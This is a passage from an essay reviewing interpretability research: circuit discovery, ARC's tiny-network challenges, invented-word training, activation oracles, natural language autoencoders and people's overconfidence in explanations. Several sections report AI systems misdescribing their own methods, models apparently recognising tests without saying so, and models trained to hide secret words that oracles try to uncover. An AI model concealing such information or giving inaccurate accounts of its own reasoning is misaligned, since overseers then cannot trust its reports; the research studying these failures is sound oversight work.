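Yavuz (2026) tested groups of 12 neurons in three small language models by trying all 4,096 subsets of each group (*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*). The questions took two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Scar. Copying in the neurons' activations from a question about the first step usually made the model answer "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed which answer the model preferred, two subsets with no neurons in common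 could each change it too. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

The most hopeful reply is that these are different views of the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, some using common words and others using rare words. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare words also didn't disrupt the task. If this is typical, researchers who extract different circuits may still have found the same strategy.

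The copying example may not be typical, because copying is a very simple task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found through different but defensible analyses were not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds evidence that a model can handle examples of a single task in different ways, so a single circuit for the whole task would mix several mechanisms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons vary from one example to the next.

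How much this matters depends on what people want from the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A learner can similarly use either description of XOR, and may as well choose the easier one. The choice matters if two descriptions of a chess program agree on every position tested so far but disagree on the next. A chess player could then find out which works better by playing, without knowing which one the program uses. Someone trying to predict where the program will fail does need to know which one it uses, as with the Clock and Pizza methods of addition.

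### A network with 432 parameters

Even very small networks, which might avoid most of these problems, can be hard to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (mostly weights) that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 and did not succeed.

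ARC applies its usual test, estimating a network's accuracy from its structure instead of from samples. The simplest network in its account has ten parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. ARC calculated from the weights that the network should make about one mistake in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

For a full understanding, ARC also requires that the explanation leave few coincidences unexplained. ARC counts the surprising facts that researchers had to read off the weights and measures them in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For the ten-parameter network, researchers checked 14 signs and sizes and made four comparisons, for 18 bits. They also confirmed that two pairs of numbers matched to within one part in 2¹¹, which added 11 bits per pair. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than training needed to select such an accurate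 network, so the explanation adds no unexplained coincidences. Checking every case in this way would not count as understanding a deeper network, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers one at a time and correctly identifies the second-largest 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. Some keep track of the largest number so far, and others keep track of the largest number when one recent entry is left out. This suggests a method a person can use. For the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn and taking the largest of the rest gives 9, 5, 9. The odd one out, 5, is the second-largest number.

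ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons. It is 99% accurate, which is better than the trained network. The researchers had extracted a strategy, stated it and improved on it, but they still couldn't explain most of the original network. This is because most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and the small errors in each approximate description add up.

This is encouraging for strategy reuse, but it suggests that full explanation will be hard. ARC argues that researchers will probably need to be able to explain networks of this size easily before they can fully understand a language model. But the difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. Researchers explained the larger modular addition network much better because most of its neurons followed one formula.

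Readers have made some progress on ARC's challenge since its release. One described four of the neurons with a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network's activations move along a spiral as it reads the list, with the angle indicating a position and a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. ARC responded by asking for an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from the weights. The second reader came closer by working out which neurons are active at each step, but neither posted an estimate shown to match random sampling, as the challenge required. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* also sets monthly challenges on tiny networks, such as one that counts the different symbols in a list of ten.

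### Asking the model

People can't always learn a language model's strategy by asking for it, which would be the easiest way. When Claude added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, although it had combined an estimate of the sum with a separately calculated last digit.

A person could try the same method, but would need a good estimate. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally close to 95 and 105. Rounding only the 59 gives 36 + 60 = 96, which is close enough to pick out 95. Most people would find it easier to carry the one, so the method Claude incorrectly said it used is more useful to them than its actual method.

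Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations. If so, a model asked about a strategy no human knows may instead describe the nearest method in its training data. In Schut and colleagues' terms, that answer would draw on knowledge people and the machine share, rather than knowledge only the machine has, so people wouldn't learn anything new from it.

Evidence about newer models is mostly indirect and not encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both seem to have recognised some tests without mentioning it in their output, and models released since then write out less of their reasoning. But leaving something out is different from describing the wrong method, so this evidence doesn't show whether a 2026 model would give a more accurate account of how it adds numbers.

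Asking a newer model about 36 and 59 wouldn't show whether it knows how it computes the answer, because Anthropic's findings have been public since 2025 and the model could have learned about the two paths from its training data. A better test would use a task whose solution nobody has published. Researchers could train several copies of a model to follow different hidden rules, ask each copy how it decides, and compare its explanation with the rule it was trained to follow. To rule out a lucky guess, they would also need to ask a copy without this training to infer the rule from the trained copy's answers on the task.

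## Obstacles in human understanding

A chess player can't use a direction in a network's activations until someone explains what it stands for. Orgad and colleagues call this translation a critical bottleneck. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether an AI diagnosis depends on something medically relevant, and a list of the pixels that influenced it doesn't tell her. Schut and colleagues faced the same difficulty with AlphaZero, because they had vectors for its chess ideas but no descriptions of them.

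### Concepts without words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words for the concepts machines learn. Their premise is that people and machines categorize the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give the machine's concept its own name, so that nobody assumes it matches the human one.

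Some researchers accept that a long description could do the same job as a single word, but argue that people can't easily build on long descriptions. Anyone who knows the word "house", for example, can form "houseboat" and "courthouse". A useful word also has to be neither too narrow nor too broad. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" is so general that it conveys almost nothing.

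Their method, neologism learning, adds an invented word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers put the new word into requests such as "Give me a ~ answer" and pair each request with an answer that shows the intended concept. In its simplest form, training then solves

$$\min_{e}\; -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i(e)\big)$$

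where *e* is the new word's embedding, *xᵢ* is a request containing the word, *yᵢ* is the matching answer and θ stands for the model's existing weights. Only *e* changes, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word. A version that also trains on answers without the concept works better.

In an early test, the researchers had Google's small model Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the best and worst of them. They then asked Gemma for answers that were "extremely" what the word described, and for answers that were the reverse. Gemma scored the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. The reversed requests also helped show which answers Gemma rates poorly. In response to one, it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, and refusals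 were often what it scored lowest.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They measured how far each new word moved the model, Gemma, from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. Gemma's answers normally ran to about 43 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a word that reduced its answers to 22 sentences would close half the gap. On average the new words closed 92% of the gap, although the word for long answers closed only 36%.

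The researchers then asked Gemma what its new words meant. A second model condensed Gemma's replies into an instruction for each word, and the researchers used that instruction in place of the word. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, though nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. Single-word synonyms did much worse.

One synonym Gemma generated for the word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack", which few people would guess means "brief". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four.

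A person may not understand a description that works on a model. The researchers tested the descriptions only on models. They could test them on people by giving someone the description of a new word and asking them to pick out the answers that fit it.

People had also chosen all seven concepts and could already name them. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a word for something closer to a machine's own concept: answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. A person could use this word to get such answers without knowing what makes them more probable.

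### Do machines and people arrive at the same concepts?

New words would matter less if machines learned mostly human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), gives a reason to expect this. The hypothesis is that most of the world can be summarised by a small amount of information, and that many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, will find roughly the same summaries. For example, a balloon contains far too many gas molecules to track, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything they care about from the gas's temperature, pressure and volume.

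Some evidence supports the hypothesis. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet the values it gave the pieces came close to those in chess textbooks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models and image models treat the same things as similar. The two agree if, for example, a language model places the caption of a beach photo near captions of harbours and an image model places the photo near photos of harbours. Better language models agreed more with image models. But the highest agreement was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the study did not compare models with people.

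Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between people and machines to grow. They think it narrowed while machines were catching up, but that machines that overtake people will have concepts people don't have. They also note that one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's answer, for reasons nobody can understand. Chess offers some support for a growing gap, since Stockfish's count of material became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers as AlphaZero got stronger. The example of the word "lack" suggests that two models can share a concept that people don't, though models from the same company may have learned it from similar data.

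These results conflict less than they seem to. The hypothesis is about summaries of the world and has little bearing on the quirks of a text predictor. It also doesn't imply that people already have every natural concept. Temperature, for example, was a good summary of a gas long before anyone could measure it. If the hypothesis is true, people should be able to learn many of a machine's concepts, though they may need to be taught.

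### Turning activations into text

Researchers can train a model to describe activations in ordinary language instead of inventing words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to accept activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them. The roughly one million training examples were of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third kind, the trained model had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

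The researchers then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. On instructions hidden in code, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. But a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

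In another test, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions about the person correctly, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The researchers warn that oracles often guess wrong and give no sign of being unsure.

A describing model's correct answer may not come from the model under study. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined the method that activation oracles build on. In one of its usual tests, a model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the describing model has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave a describing model the text but no activations. With Llama 3, it was right 64% of the time with or without the activations.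 With Ministral, it was right 68% of the time without them and 61% with them. When the describing model had information that the model under study lacked, it often used that information in its answer.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the similar problem that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text and use it to answer. The tests with secrets are harder to pass this way because the secrets aren't in the text. But a model describing a chess program's activations might still rely on ideas it learned from chess books.

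Natural language autoencoders don't need questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies of the model on summaries written by another Claude model, then train the copies together. Without the summaries, the first copy writes nonsense. After training on the summaries alone, the rebuilt activations capture 30–40% of the variation in the originals, and joint training raises this to 60–80%.

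Some of the descriptions have helped to explain strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker early on. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

In another test, Opus 4.6 could tell from its instructions that it would be rewarded for even numbers. When a user then asked for an odd number, it usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the description of its activations so that even numbers were "penalized", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed.

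Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the model may have responded to the edit as it would to a new instruction. The experiment shows that this internal state affects the answer, but the state might not be a belief. More broadly, they object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents.

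The details in these descriptions are often false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released and found that the source text did not support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. One text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart. The description, from an autoencoder that Lek and colleagues had trained, contained three other names, all invented.

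However, another model could answer 79–86% of simple questions about the texts from the released autoencoders' descriptions alone, and could pick the true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. The descriptions usually get the subject right, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for general themes, and trust a detail more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The judge compared the descriptions' claims only with the text, so some unsupported claims may still be true of the model, such as those about what it expects to come next.

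In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions considerably more accurate by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Another test had a model answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out any steps, and checked whether the descriptions of its activations mentioned a technique, such as a standard formula. The score rose at first but fell with longer training, even though the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. This may be because naming the technique does little to help rebuild the activation. The test also counted any technique that was plausible for the problem, so a high score wouldn't show that the model had used the technique named.

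A strategy is a procedure, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their tool can't yet show the algorithms a model carries out. For now, it shows what a model is thinking about better than it shows how the model reaches an answer. This limitation may help explain a result in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In a test similar to the simulatability tests, AI systems predicted how a model's behaviour would change if its prompt changed. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders gave them no advantage over reading the transcript, and both kinds of autoencoder made one of the AI systems worse at predicting.

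### Learning through dialogue

A fixed description can't respond when the reader is confused. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should teach people through conversation instead. The model would keep track of what the learner knows and offer help without waiting for the learner to ask the right question.

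In one thought experiment, a version of AlphaZero can talk. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, so it introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. The player can ask why another move fails, which the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study could not do.

Nobody has built this system, and Kim and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples. They accept that the approach depends on the model's cooperation, so it suits teaching better than detecting deception. They suggest that researchers make it harder for a model to mislead people by changing its internals during the conversation and checking whether its explanations match the effects. This would also help when an honest model describes the wrong method, as Claude did with addition.

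Dialogue is hard to evaluate because the learner's replies shape the lesson, so each person receives a different one. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for the learners. But a model might understand an explanation like "lack" even if a person would not, so researchers would still need to test whether people played better after the lesson.

### What a person can carry out

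Even a clear strategy may take too much calculation for a person to use. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second. A person examining one position a second would need almost 17 hours to get through that many.

People can still use ideas that reduce the search. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, the opponent has 30 replies to each, and the player then has 30 more. Looking at every sequence means examining 30³, or 27,000, positions. A player who considers only three moves at each step examines 27, but may miss the best move. The most useful thing to learn from AlphaZero may therefore be which moves to consider, such as a queen's retreat in the middle of an attack.

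People can also reuse short procedures. In chess, a player can count moves to see whether a king will catch a pawn instead of searching through all their moves, and a flowchart can tell someone when to stop gathering information. Rules like these work when the answer depends on a few things a person can see, but fail when a small difference elsewhere on the board changes the result, or when the decision depends on thousands of weak signals, as subtraction does in Llama 3.

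A person can learn to win a chess ending that a computer has solved, even if they can't memorise the solution or match its efficiency. The American grandmaster Walter Browne showed this in the late 1970s, when he bet that he could win with a queen against a rook within 50 moves, the limit under the rules. His opponent was a computer that looked up the best defence in a complete table of positions. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne failed. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again from a similar position, and won on the 50th move.

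### Strategies that nobody would recognise

A person may also reject a good strategy because they can't see that it would work. Yudkowsky calls the extreme case strong cognitive uncontainability. His example is someone from the tenth century who wants to cool a house. They might think of moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they wouldn't think of an air conditioner. Even with the exact plans, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because it relies on facts they don't know, such as that a gas gets hotter when compressed and colder when it expands.

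Similarly, an AI system that knew more than people about how the world works could propose a plan whose value nobody could judge from the plan itself. The argument is sound, but the person in the example lacks information, not intelligence. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this, since the strategy is unrecognisable only to someone who hasn't learned the background. A teacher could explain it and demonstrate the important facts one at a time, for instance by letting the learner feel a pump warm up as it compresses air. Nobody knows how long such a lesson would take for a superhuman strategy.

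People can also judge a strategy by its results. In Brinkmann and colleagues' second experiment, most players chose to learn from the highest scorer. In mathematics, Lean can confirm a proof before anyone understands it.

People can judge a strategy by its results only if they have a clear measure of success and it is practical to repeat the trial. A Go player can test a strange move in a hundred games, but a government can't test a 30-year economic plan that way. When people can try a plan only once, or its results take decades to appear, they can't easily tell a brilliant strategy from a harmful one. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest in these cases. It is weaker in chess, where players know all the rules and can play on to see where a move leads. Even so, one grandmaster still found AlphaZero's pawn advance "not natural" after studying it.

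### Feeling sure without understanding

People can also accept an explanation too easily. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. The researchers called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

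In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training how much each input had contributed to a model's individual predictions. From these explanations, people formed an impression of how the whole model worked, but they became less confident in that impression when the researchers tested them. Similarly, Hase and Bansal's participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them.

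False confidence can also affect decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people make decisions with advice from an AI system. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate than advice alone did. Descriptions of activations may be especially persuasive because they read like a first-hand account of the model's thoughts. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will treat them as testimony, or treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof that nothing is wrong.

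Students can misjudge how much they learn from an AI, even one designed to tutor them. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam when none of them could use AI, and they didn't think they had done worse. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127%. Students who had used it did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI, but believed they had done better.
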